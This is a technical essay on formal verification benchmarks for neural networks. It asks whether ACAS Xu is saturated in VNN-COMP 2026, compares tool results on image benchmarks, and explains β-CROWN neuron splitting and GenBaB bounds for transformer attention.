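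The competition's rules make unproved answers worthwhile for a tool that is usually right. If p is the probability that an "unsat" answer is correct, giving it pays on average when

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

that is, when p is above 93.75 percent. If both cGAN penalties were for false "unsat" answers, SobolBox was right in 204 of 206 cases, or 99 percent. On ACAS Xu, its violations alone would have given it a score of 22.6, and the unproved answers raised that to 84.4. An error rate of one in a hundred is good enough to gain points but would be alarming in a certificate for an aircraft.

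The penalty also applies only if another tool finds a counterexample. If every tool misses it, a false "unsat" counts as correct, whether it came from sampling or from a bug in a verifier. Ladner and colleagues name requiring a proof with every "unsat" answer as a long-term goal. Under that rule, SobolBox would keep credit for the 42 violations it found on ACAS Xu but lose credit for all 115 true properties.

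## Is ACAS Xu saturated?

ACAS Xu is saturated as a contest between the best verifiers, because three of them solved all 186 instances in 2026. It still isn't trivial, since a deliberately simple verifier solved only half of the instances. Critics who call ACAS Xu "solved" and defenders who call it useful can both cite these results, because saturation can mean more than one thing.

### Three tests of saturation

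The usual definition of saturation, that the best tools score too close to the maximum to be told apart, says nothing about the rest of the field, or about how sophisticated a tool has to be to get there. Three tests cover these points:

- **Ceiling:** do the best tools solve every instance? If they do, the benchmark can't show which of them is better, and it can't record any further progress they make.
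- **Spread:** are most tools close to the maximum? If they are, a good score says little about a tool's rank even outside the top few.
- **Baseline:** does a minimal method solve nearly everything? If it does, the benchmark doesn't require the techniques that researchers are trying to improve.

LSNC-ReLU, the small six-input benchmark from control theory, meets one test of saturation but not another. In 2026, two tools solved all 80 instances, which leaves no room for a higher score. But the next best tool solved nine, so the benchmark still clearly separates those two from the rest.

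Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a verifier that never splits, partly to apply the baseline test. He also wanted to measure how much a non-expert can verify with simple techniques and modest hardware, and to find cases where sophisticated tools waste time on easy problems. In a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, he proposes calling a benchmark "largely solved" if a verifier this simple solves almost all of it, because researchers can then learn little from it about whether their tools are still improving.

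### ACAS Xu in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how many instances each tool solved in the last two competitions. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A dash means the tool did not take part that year.

| Tool | Developed at | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Penalties in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
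| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 186 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | 185 | 186 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | – | 186 | 0 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 183 | 184 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 186 | 183 | 0 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 186 | 183 | 1 |
| Bright | University of Kent | – | 179 | 0 |
| ACT | University of New South Wales | – | 178 | 3 |
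| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 110 | 177 | 0 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 161 | 157 | 0 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | – | 118 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | – | 92 | 0 |
| Agate | (independent) | – | 85 | 46 |

The 2025 and 2026 competitions offered the same choice of rented machines, allowed six hours per benchmark, and gave the same points. But PyRAT moved from a machine with 64 processor cores to one with a GPU, and the treatment of counterexamples changed. In 2025 the organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore published one ranking with no tolerance, which the table uses, and another with a tolerance of 0.000001. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the property's conditions exactly, but a tool kept its points if the output missed by no more than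 0.0001.

### The ceiling

Some tools could solve all of ACAS Xu by 2025 at the latest. Three did so that year and three in 2026, but only α,β-CROWN did so in both years. It combines bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, and it won the competition overall in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, solved all of ACAS Xu at its first attempt. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant.

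The leading tools also finished well within the time limit. The slowest answers listed for Vibecheck and PyRAT in 2026 took about 18 and 25 seconds, so both tools would have solved the same instances with a limit of 30 seconds instead of 116. Earlier competitions awarded a bonus for speed, which could separate tools that solved the same instances, but the organisers dropped it in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

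ACAS Xu no longer affects the ranking of the top tools. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT all scored the full 100 points on it, so α,β-CROWN's 530-point lead over PyRAT across the main track's 24 benchmarks came entirely from other benchmarks.

### The spread

Nine of the thirteen tools solved at least 95 percent of the ACAS Xu instances in 2026. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but the choice matters little here because the ninth tool solved 177 instances and the tenth solved 157. Counting each instance once per tool, the top nine tools left 32 of 1,674 unsolved.

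Every established verifier in the competition was above 95 percent. The four tools below the line are unusual. SobolBox samples and does not prove anything, SuperSimple is minimal by design, Agate was an early implementation with a serious bug, and n2v was a new rewrite of NNV in another programming language.

The misses are also concentrated, with 14 of the 32 on just four instances. The pattern of answers suggests that the numbered results follow the usual order of the properties. If so, the four instances are property 2 on two of the few networks where it holds, property 3 on the first network, and property 6. Comparisons of serious tools on ACAS Xu therefore depend largely on a few of its 186 instances.

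With so few hard instances, small differences in the number solved may be noise. NeuralSAT solved 186 instances in 2025 and 183 in 2026, when it failed to find three of the violations. Both competition reports list the same version of the program and the same type of machine. If those entries are right, a tool can solve three fewer instances without any change to its code. Three instances also separated the joint winners from joint fifth place in 2026.

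Tools with similar scores on ACAS Xu can differ greatly in ability. NNV solved 95 percent of it, but its total over the main track was less than half that of the winner, α,β-CROWN. CORA solved 99 percent, and its total was lower than NNV's. Some of this is due to coverage, since CORA has results on 13 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on all 24, but neither total was predictable from the ACAS Xu results.

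### The baseline

SuperSimple solved 92 of the 186 instances, or 49.5 percent. By Kaulen's rule, ACAS Xu is a long way from "largely solved".

Its successes follow a clear pattern. It found 38 of the 47 violations, so most of the counterexamples are easy to find. Proofs were harder. All 54 of its proofs are for properties 3 and 4, which concern an intruder straight ahead at short range and so cover small regions:

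| Property | Networks on which it holds | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 25 |
| 4 | 42 | 29 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 4 | 0 |

SuperSimple is arguably the wrong baseline, since splitting the inputs is the obvious thing to try on these networks. Agate does this, and it proved 85 properties, including all 54 that SuperSimple proved. Together, Agate's proofs and SuperSimple's counterexamples would have solved 123 instances, or 66 percent. That is a fairer estimate of what simple methods can do here, and it still leaves about a third of the benchmark unsolved.

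However, most of that remaining third is property 1 checked on different networks, which accounts for 42 of the 63 instances that neither simple tool solved. Without property 1, the combined tool would solve 120 of 141 instances, or 85 percent. Property 1 also barely separates the established tools. The nine leaders proved it in 404 of 405 attempts, and the exception was a timeout by NNV on one network.

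So ACAS Xu meets the ceiling and spread tests but fails the baseline test, partly because 45 of its instances check the same property. It can still help researchers find out whether a new verifier works at all, but counting solved instances can't show that a new method beats the state of the art.

### Other benchmarks are saturated too

On 14 of the 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026, at least one tool solved every instance. On one of these, which uses vision transformers, a single tool reported 200 proofs and the next best reported 123, so 13 may be a safer count. By the ceiling test alone, more than half of the benchmarks would therefore count as saturated. The table shows how eight of the benchmarks do on all three tests, in order of the number of inputs that Ladner and colleagues list. "No result" means that SuperSimple does not appear in the results for that benchmark.

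| Benchmark | Inputs | Solved by the best tool | Tools that solved at least 95% | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 100% | 7 | no result |
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 9 | 25.0% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100% | 9 | 49.5% |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 100% | 2 | no result |
| safeNLP | 30 | 100% | 3 | 76.2% |
| cora_2024 | 784 or 3,072 | 84.4% | 0 | 81.7% |
| malbeware | about 4,000 | 100% | 7 | 99.3% |
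| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 99.0% | 7 | no result |

Malbeware is the most saturated benchmark in the table. It consists of 150 instances on malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs. SuperSimple, which has no branch and bound, found all 29 violations and proved 120 of the 121 true properties. It tied with NeuralSAT and Bright for second place, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT, and only α,β-CROWN solved the remaining instance. By Kaulen's rule, Malbeware should be retired. ACAS Xu is a much better test of a verifier's ability to split.

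As with ReluVal on handwritten digits, the number of inputs hardly mattered as long as the bounds stayed tight. One round of bound propagation was enough for nearly all of the malware properties, so the tools rarely had to split anything. An image benchmark made of such instances is easier than ACAS Xu, even though it looks more demanding.

MetaRoom is another high-dimensional benchmark, which uses images of rooms from a camera that moves by on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools each solved 99 of its 100 instances, and four more each solved at least 96.

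A benchmark can also list many more inputs than its properties vary at once. Seven tools solved all 62 instances of a Collins Aerospace benchmark whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. These networks have 400 to 800 inputs, according to the competition's overview, but the benchmark's robustness properties change only 2 to 16 of them at a time. So, unlike malbeware, it is not clear evidence of saturation in high dimensions.

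Linearizenn, a benchmark of aircraft-taxiing networks that also have few inputs, has even more tools at or near the top score than ACAS Xu. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, while SuperSimple solved only 15. Like ACAS Xu, linearizenn needs more than one pass of bound propagation, but nearly every tool that does more than that solves every instance. LSNC-ReLU also has few inputs, yet it isn't saturated.

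A benchmark can stop being informative even when no tool is near the maximum score. The cora_2024 benchmark (from the developers of the CORA tool) has 180 instances on image classifiers. The two best tools each solved 152 and SuperSimple, a minimal tool, solved 147, a gap of only five, compared with 94 on ACAS Xu. A simple method can solve most of the instances, and even the best tools could not solve most of the others within the limit of about 30 seconds per instance. In 2026, cora_2024 therefore distinguished a basic tool from an advanced one far less well than ACAS Xu did. Its best score was 84.4 percent, so it may have more room to measure progress than ACAS Xu if verifiers start to solve the remaining 28 instances.

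### What a saturated benchmark can still catch

The usual reply to the charge of saturation is that a benchmark can be useful without ranking the best tools, because it can also reveal weak or faulty ones. The ACAS Xu results contain examples of both.

ACAS Xu still leaves plenty of room for improvement for tools such as NNV and n2v. NNV, which had been behind other tools, rose from 110 solved instances in 2025 to 177 in 2026. Its successor, n2v, solved every instance of the Collins benchmark but only 118 of ACAS Xu, so ACAS Xu gave n2v's developers more useful information.

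Errors in a verification tool are easier to detect on a benchmark whose answers are known. Several tools have independently solved all of ACAS Xu and agree on every answer, so comparing a new tool's results with theirs will reveal a false proof, which might go unnoticed on a harder benchmark.

Three tools received penalties on ACAS Xu in 2026:

- **ACT** solved 178 instances but incurred three penalties, apparently on properties 5, 9 and 10. All three properties hold, so ACT must have reported violations without valid counterexamples. The penalties cut its score from 95.7 to 71.5 and dropped it below SobolBox. Only one other benchmark in the main track caught an error by ACT.
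- **nnenum** had a perfect result in 2025. In 2026 it got one penalty, on a violated property, and missed two other violations. The results don't show whether it claimed a false proof or returned an invalid counterexample. It also received 54 penalties on safeNLP, where it had none the year before, so the single error on ACAS Xu may have been a symptom of a wider problem.
- **Agate** received 46 penalties and finished with −6,050 points because of its bug with counterexamples. The same bug cost it points on 16 other benchmarks, so ACAS Xu was not needed to find it.

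Having no penalties on ACAS Xu is much weaker evidence about a tool's soundness than having one. In 2026, eight tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track, and five of them had no penalties on ACAS Xu. SuperSimple made 14 errors on a set of synthetic logic puzzles, and even α,β-CROWN made one on a benchmark designed to catch false proofs. NeuralSAT had no penalties on ACAS Xu but 94 elsewhere, 86 of them on safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer.

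## Does success on ACAS Xu carry over to image networks?

Success on ACAS Xu carries over only partly to image networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved every ACAS Xu instance, but they solved 80, 79 and 59.5 percent, respectively, of a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers. CORA solved 98.9 percent of ACAS Xu but has no result on the image benchmark, although it entered. One reason is that the two problems call for different methods. On images, a verifier has to split neurons instead of inputs and compute tight bounds very quickly.

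### Why cutting one pixel hardly helps

A small artificial network shows the difference. It takes an image of 784 pixels, each between −1 and 1, and computes their average s, which also lies between −1 and 1. Its output is

f = ReLU(s) − 2 · ReLU(s − 0.5) + 0.1,

and the property to prove is f > 0. Call the first neuron A and the second B. (B sits one layer after A, and a neuron that is always active carries s forward to it.) The property holds, because f equals 0.1 when s is negative, rises to 0.6 at s = 0.5 and falls back to 0.1 at s = 1.

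Both neurons are unstable, so a verifier that uses CROWN bounds encloses each of them between straight lines. The output subtracts B, so a lower limit on f needs an upper limit on B. The line through the two ends of B's range gives ReLU(s − 0.5) ≤ 0.25(s + 1). For A the verifier needs a lower limit, and ReLU(s) ≥ αs is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. Together these give

f ≥ (α − 0.5)s − 0.4.

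The best choice is α = 0.5, which removes s and leaves a lower limit of −0.4. That doesn't prove the property, so the verifier has to split something.

Halving the range of one pixel moves one end of the range of s by 1/784 and gives lower limits of −0.3997 and −0.3990 on the two halves. With only such cuts, every box would need at least 331 of them, which would make more than 10^99 boxes.

Splitting neuron B settles the property at once. Where B is inactive, f = ReLU(s) + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. Where B is active, f = ReLU(s) − 2s + 1.1, which is at least 1.1 − s and therefore at least 0.1. The split separates bright images from dark ones, which no cut along a single pixel can do, and it works as well for a million pixels as for 784. A real network has thousands of neurons that respond to different combinations of pixels, so a verifier may still need many splits.

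Neuron splitting is older than the image benchmarks. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex and Planet, another early verifier, are both forms of branch and bound that split neurons. In this framework, a developer can change what to split and how to compute bounds independently. Bunel and colleagues report a speed-up of almost two orders of magnitude over earlier methods and attribute it to better bounds, a different type of branching and better strategies for choosing where to branch.

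Bunel and colleagues also compare how Planet and Reluplex relax an unstable neuron. Planet uses the slanted upper line from the example, while Reluplex uses a constant, the largest value the neuron can take. With that constant, the lower limit on f would have been −0.9 instead of −0.4, and looser bounds lead to more splits.

### How β-CROWN splits a neuron

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that the β in α,β-CROWN stands for. The method repeats four steps until it has proved every subproblem.

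**Relax.** The verifier replaces each unstable neuron with straight lines, as above. It then substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, until it has a single linear formula in the pixels, a·x + c. If each pixel may move by up to ε from its value in an image x₀, the smallest value of this formula is

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|),

because each pixel simply moves to whichever end lowers the result. More pixels only make the sum longer. This is why bound propagation copes with large images.

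Next, the verifier picks a neuron to split. Under the BaBSR rule, it quickly estimates how much each split would raise the lower limit and picks the split with the highest estimate. Under FSB, a later rule, it shortlists the best few candidates and runs bound propagation on each before choosing one.

**Constrain.** Suppose the rule makes a poor choice and picks A in the example. In the half where A is active, s ≥ 0 and ReLU(s) = s, so the lower limit becomes 0.5s − 0.4. Plain CROWN would minimise this over the whole range of s and get −0.9 at s = −1, which is worse than before the split. The point s = −1 lies outside this half, but a list of pixel ranges can't express the condition s ≥ 0. β-CROWN builds the condition into the formula with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

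f ≥ 0.5s − 0.4 − βs.

Since s is never negative in this half, subtracting βs cannot raise the right-hand side, so the limit stays valid whatever β is. With β = 0.5, s cancels and the limit is −0.4 again. In the inactive half, the verifier adds βs instead and also gets −0.4.

For a general network with many splits, the result has the form

f ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over allowed x of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c ],

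where β now lists one multiplier per split, and P and q translate the split conditions into conditions on the pixels.

The verifier optimises the slopes α and the multipliers β by gradient ascent, a kind of calculation that GPUs and machine-learning software are built for. It can stop after a few steps without risking a false proof, because every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid limit. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the limits on the earlier neurons stay fixed, the best α and β give the same answer as a linear program that includes the split conditions.

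β-CROWN can then do better than that linear program by improving the limits on the hidden neurons too. In the example, s ≥ 0 means that B's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of from −1.5 to 0.5. B's upper line becomes 0.5s, so f ≥ s − s + 0.1 = 0.1, which proves this half. In the other half B is always inactive and f is again at least 0.1. Giving every hidden neuron its own α and β for this purpose would take too many variables, so neurons in the same layer share them.

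The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible subproblems. For example, if B is active and A is inactive, s must be both at least 0.5 and below 0. With the same multiplier for both conditions, the added terms are −β(s − 0.5) + βs = 0.5β, which grows without bound as β rises. The lower limit therefore passes zero, and the verifier discards the case. Without multipliers, CROWN can't detect such cases, so a verifier built on it needs a slow linear-program solver to be complete.

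### What fast bounds achieve

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three small networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. The table gives averages for the network they call Base.

| Method | Bounds for each subproblem | Subproblems | Seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Linear programs on a CPU | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
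| Fast-and-Complete | CROWN on a GPU, without split conditions | 119,523 | 695 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR rule | β-CROWN on a GPU | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB rule | β-CROWN on a GPU | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |

The first and third methods choose neurons by the same rule, so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds. The linear programs took about 2.3 seconds per subproblem, while β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond and could examine 500 times as many subproblems in a tenth of the time. Some of this advantage comes from the GPU, and most of the running times for rival methods come from their developers' papers. Choosing neurons more carefully then halved the time.

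β-CROWN's results on handwritten digits suggest that the number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty, and that a small network with many inputs can be harder to verify than a large one. One fully connected network, 5 × 100, is not much bigger than an ACAS Xu network but has 784 inputs. β-CROWN proved 69.9 percent of the images robust, and an attack found counterexamples for enough others that at most 84.2 percent could be robust. That leaves about 14 percent undecided, after an average of 102 seconds per image. On a larger convolutional network, ConvBig, β-CROWN proved 79.3 percent out of a possible 80.4, taking an average of 3.1 seconds per image. The networks differ in more than size, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

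### Three image benchmarks

The table compares three of the competition's image benchmarks with ACAS Xu to show what image verification involves. The figures come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters per network | Inputs that may vary | Instances | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 13,000 | up to 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
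| TinyImageNet | 1 | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes on average |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs with 100 and 200 classes. Their benchmarks use residual networks, in which shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to its output. The networks have 17 or 19 convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Each instance concerns one test image and asks whether any small change to its pixels can alter the classification. (The benchmark's description says that the TinyImageNet pictures are 64 pixels wide, but 9,408 inputs would correspond to 56 by 56 pixels in three colours, so the network probably sees a cropped image.)

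The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, removed the images that plain CROWN bounds could prove robust. About 18 percent of the remaining CIFAR-100 instances have known counterexamples, and the team kept these instances to catch unsound tools. The filter worked as intended, since SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN bounds, proved nothing on either benchmark.

The 80 percent of CIFAR-100 instances that α,β-CROWN solves come from a selection of harder cases. Nobody filtered the ACAS Xu properties, so the drop from 100 percent on ACAS Xu overstates how much harder image networks are in general. Comparing tools avoids this problem, since all the tools were tested on the same instances. Filtering ACAS Xu in the same way wouldn't separate the leading tools, since they solve all of it.

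VGG-16 classifies larger photographs, and Stanley Bak proposed it to test whether verifiers can handle a very big network. Some of its properties let all 150,528 input values vary, but others vary a single pixel. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the image, so changing one pixel does not affect most of the first layer. A single-pixel property has a smaller effective input dimension than ACAS Xu. This may help explain why α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties on VGG-16 but missed a fifth of the CIFAR-100 instances, whose networks are at least 36 times smaller. The longer time limit probably helped too.

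### The same tools on both kinds of problem

The table shows the percentage of instances each tool solved in 2026. A dash means the tool did not enter the benchmark, and "no result" means it entered but does not appear in the published results. SobolBox and Agate entered none of the three image benchmarks.

| Tool | ACAS Xu | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 100 |
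| Vibecheck | 100 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| PyRAT | 100 | 59.5 | 55.0 | 83.3 |
| CORA | 98.9 | no result | no result | – |
| NeuralSAT | 98.4 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 83.3 |
| nnenum | 98.4 | – | – | no result |
| Bright | 96.2 | 61.0 | 70.0 | – |
| ACT | 95.7 | 24.5 | no result | no result |
| NNV | 95.2 | 52.5 | 45.0 | no result |
| n2v | 63.4 | 16.0 | 17.5 | no result |
| SuperSimple | 49.5 | 16.5 | 17.5 | no result |

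On CIFAR-100, the tools differed mostly in how many properties they proved. No tool found more than 33 violations, and SuperSimple found that many with a simple gradient attack. The number of proofs ranged from 127 for α,β-CROWN to none for SuperSimple and n2v. n2v had proved 80 properties on ACAS Xu, so its ability to prove properties did not carry over to these networks.

The clearest contrast is between PyRAT and Bright. PyRAT was much faster on ACAS Xu, taking under 2 seconds on each of four true instances that appear to be property 2, while Bright took between 50 and 99 seconds. But on TinyImageNet, Bright proved 104 properties and PyRAT proved 75. Bright's developers say it computes bounds on the GPU with methods from the CROWN family, including β-CROWN. Since PyRAT switches from splitting inputs to splitting neurons on large networks, its speed on ACAS Xu is probably weak evidence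 of how well it handles images.

Earlier tools had the same division. MN-BaB, which came second in 2022, normally used bound propagation with branch and bound but could also split the input region. Its developers said they chose the mode by hand for each benchmark or type of network, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). A benchmark score for such a tool may reflect only one of its methods.

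CORA's missing results are harder to interpret. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, so CORA probably solved none of the 400 instances on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It can handle convolutions, since it solved 90 of the 100 MetaRoom instances, and it solved 11 of 12 on cersyve, whose small networks have residual connections. Its method encloses sets of values in zonotopes and splits inputs and neurons together, which may be too slow or need too much memory on networks with millions of parameters. CORA may also have a problem with one particular operation in these networks. Its result shows that a tool can do almost perfectly on ACAS Xu and fail on image networks, but it is weak evidence about why.

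### Could something else explain the gap?

Unsupported layers are an obstacle to verifying image networks. In 2022, nnenum's developers borrowed code that converts max-pooling, an operation in VGG-16, into ReLU layers so that the tool could analyse such networks. They added some support for residual connections only in 2026. Missing support could explain why ACT and CORA have no result on some benchmarks, but it doesn't explain PyRAT's score on CIFAR-100. PyRAT solved 119 of the 200 instances, and each of the two networks accounts for only 100, so it must have solved instances on both. The same reasoning applies to NeuralSAT, Bright and NNV.

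Time limits don't explain much by themselves either, since the 100-second limit is close to the 116 seconds allowed for ACAS Xu. A bigger network gets through fewer rounds of bound propagation in the same time, because each round takes longer. But more time might not help much. In the CIFAR-10 experiments from 2021, β-CROWN solved over 90 percent of the properties within 10 seconds, yet left 3 percent of those on the Base network undecided after an hour. Hardware doesn't explain the leading tools' results, because α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, Bright and CORA all ran on the same type of machine with a GPU.

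Tuning probably matters more. Competitors may choose settings for each benchmark, and NNV's developers say they do so. On larger networks, NNV can also use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of the 93 CIFAR-100 properties it reported as true may not be proved. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs without tuning, yet on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it beat PyRAT, one of the joint winners on ACAS Xu.

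A more serious objection is that the CIFAR-100 networks may favour some tools. The α,β-CROWN team trained them with CROWN bounds, and training with a type of bound tends to make that type tight. This would help tools that compute similar bounds, including Bright and Vibecheck, more than PyRAT and CORA, which use zonotopes. Part of PyRAT's gap may come from how these networks were trained. On VGG-16, which Bak proposed, PyRAT did as well as NeuralSAT and solved only one instance fewer than Vibecheck. But VGG-16 is a weak test of this explanation because it has only 18 instances, some of them single-pixel properties.

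### The strongest tools lead on both

Defenders of ACAS Xu can reply that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck have the highest scores on all four benchmarks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a verifier has to bound every piece whether it splits inputs or neurons, so better bounds will often improve results on both kinds of problem.

The rest of the ranking partly supports this reply. Nine tools have results on both ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100, and the rank correlation between their scores is 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. CORA is not among the nine, and counting it as having solved nothing on CIFAR-100 lowers the correlation to 0.62. The correlation also depends heavily on n2v and SuperSimple, which are near the bottom on both benchmarks.

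The ACAS Xu score is much less informative among the better tools. Seven of the tools that solved at least 95 percent of ACAS Xu have results on CIFAR-100, where they solved between 24.5 and 80 percent. n2v's ACAS Xu score is a good reason to doubt it as a verifier for image classifiers. But the ACAS Xu scores of Vibecheck and PyRAT give no reason to prefer Vibecheck, even though it solved 39 more instances than PyRAT on CIFAR-100 and 68 more on TinyImageNet.

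## What does ACAS Xu leave out of modern architectures?

ACAS Xu leaves out attention, the operation that defines a transformer. An ACAS Xu network consists entirely of ReLU functions and weighted sums whose weights are fixed after training. The image networks in the previous section are far larger, but they mostly do the same kind of arithmetic. A transformer also multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input, and it applies smooth functions that can't be split into a finite number of linear pieces.

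A tool can therefore do very well on ACAS Xu without being able to analyse a transformer. Of the nine tools that solved at least 95 percent of ACAS Xu in 2026, three (CORA, nnenum and Bright) did not enter the competition's vision transformer benchmark. NNV did enter, but *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on its latest version, states that the tool does not yet handle attention.

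### What attention adds

A transformer works on a list of vectors, one for each token. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word, and in a vision transformer it is a square patch of the image. From the vector of each token i, an attention layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, using fixed weights. It then combines the tokens in three steps:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

p_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in))

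output_i = p_i1 · v_1 + … + p_in · v_n

Here d is the length of a query and n is the number of tokens. The score s_ij determines the weight of token j in the output for token i. The second step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values. A change to the input alters both the weights p and the values v. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the greater difficulty of verifying transformers, compared with classic networks, to the products and the softmax, and says that the problem "remains underexplored".

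The simplest product is x², which arises when a query and a key both equal x. Suppose x has a range of width w. The best straight upper bound on x² is the line through the two ends of the curve, which is up to w²/4 too high. Each halving of the range reduces this error to a quarter of its previous value, but the error never reaches zero. With a ReLU, splitting the range once at zero removes the error. When the two factors are different quantities, with ranges of width w₁ and w₂, even the tightest enclosure with flat sides can be off by w₁w₂/4, and the verifier must also choose which factor's range to split.

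Softmax causes a different problem, because its weights depend on one another. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 3, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. No weight can exceed 0.576, so a verifier that bounds each weight separately computes an upper bound of 0.576 × (0 + 1 + 3) = 2.30 on the output. The true maximum is 1.94, because the second and third tokens cannot both have a weight of 0.576 at once.

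*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find this maximum exactly. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value. The output is therefore largest when the scores of tokens with above-average values are at their upper limits and all other scores are at their lower limits. After sorting the tokens by value, the verifier only has to find where to divide them, so the number of cases grows with n rather than 2^n. In the example, raising only the third score gives 1.94, and raising the second and third gives 1.69.

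This bound led to more proofs on small attention models that classify digits, clothing and photographs. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no verifier can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. Tighter bounds will have to track how the scores depend on each other and on the values, as symbolic bounds did for ReLU networks.

Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, adds more nonlinear functions. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which involves squares, a square root and a division, all of quantities that vary with the input. Batch normalisation uses a mean and a standard deviation that stay constant after training, so a verifier can treat it as a linear function.

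### How GenBaB splits a general function

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extend branch and bound to networks like these. Their method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN. It works as follows:

1. Bound the whole network once with linear bound propagation, and stop if this proves the property. Save the linear formulas that bound each hidden neuron in terms of the input.
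2. Otherwise, start a pool of open problems. Each problem is a list of ranges for the hidden neurons.
3. Take a problem from the pool. For each neuron that feeds a nonlinear function, estimate how much a split would raise the lower limit on the output, and choose the neuron with the best estimate.
4. Look up where to cut that neuron's range.
5. Bound the output on both parts, using the multipliers from β-CROWN to enforce the cut. Discard a part if the bounds prove the property there, and otherwise return it to the pool.

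The method repeats the last three steps until the pool is empty or time runs out. A GPU processes many problems at once.

GenBaB splits a neuron's range rather than the function that follows it, because one neuron may feed several functions. For instance, each entry of a query is multiplied by the matching entry of every key, so one split can tighten the bounds on all these products.

A ReLU is only worth cutting at zero, but for other nonlinear functions the verifier has to choose where to cut, and the middle of the range is often not the best place. For example, when the input to the exponential function in softmax lies between 0 and 4, a verifier can enclose the curve between the line through its ends and the tangent at the midpoint. The area between these two lines, which measures how loose the bounds are, is 81.6. Cutting the range at 2 reduces the total area to 24.8, but cutting it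 at 2.6 reduces it to 18.9, because the curve bends most at the upper end. GenBaB computes good cutting points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. This takes about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and the table can be reused for every property of that network.

The estimate in step 3 has to take little compute, because a network has many neurons to compare. GenBaB recomputes the bounds only for the functions directly after a neuron, then uses the formulas saved in step 1 to go directly back to the input. A generalised version of the older BaBSR rule discards some of the linear terms instead. On a small network with sine activations, branch and bound with BaBSR proved 9 of 100 properties. GenBaB's rule raised this to 56, and better cutting points raised it to 60.

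Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, allowing each pixel to change by 1/255. They first removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The table shows how many of the 300 remaining properties α,β-CROWN proved within five minutes each.

| Layers | Attention heads | Properties left | No splitting | ReLU splitting only | GenBaB |
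|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | | 300 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

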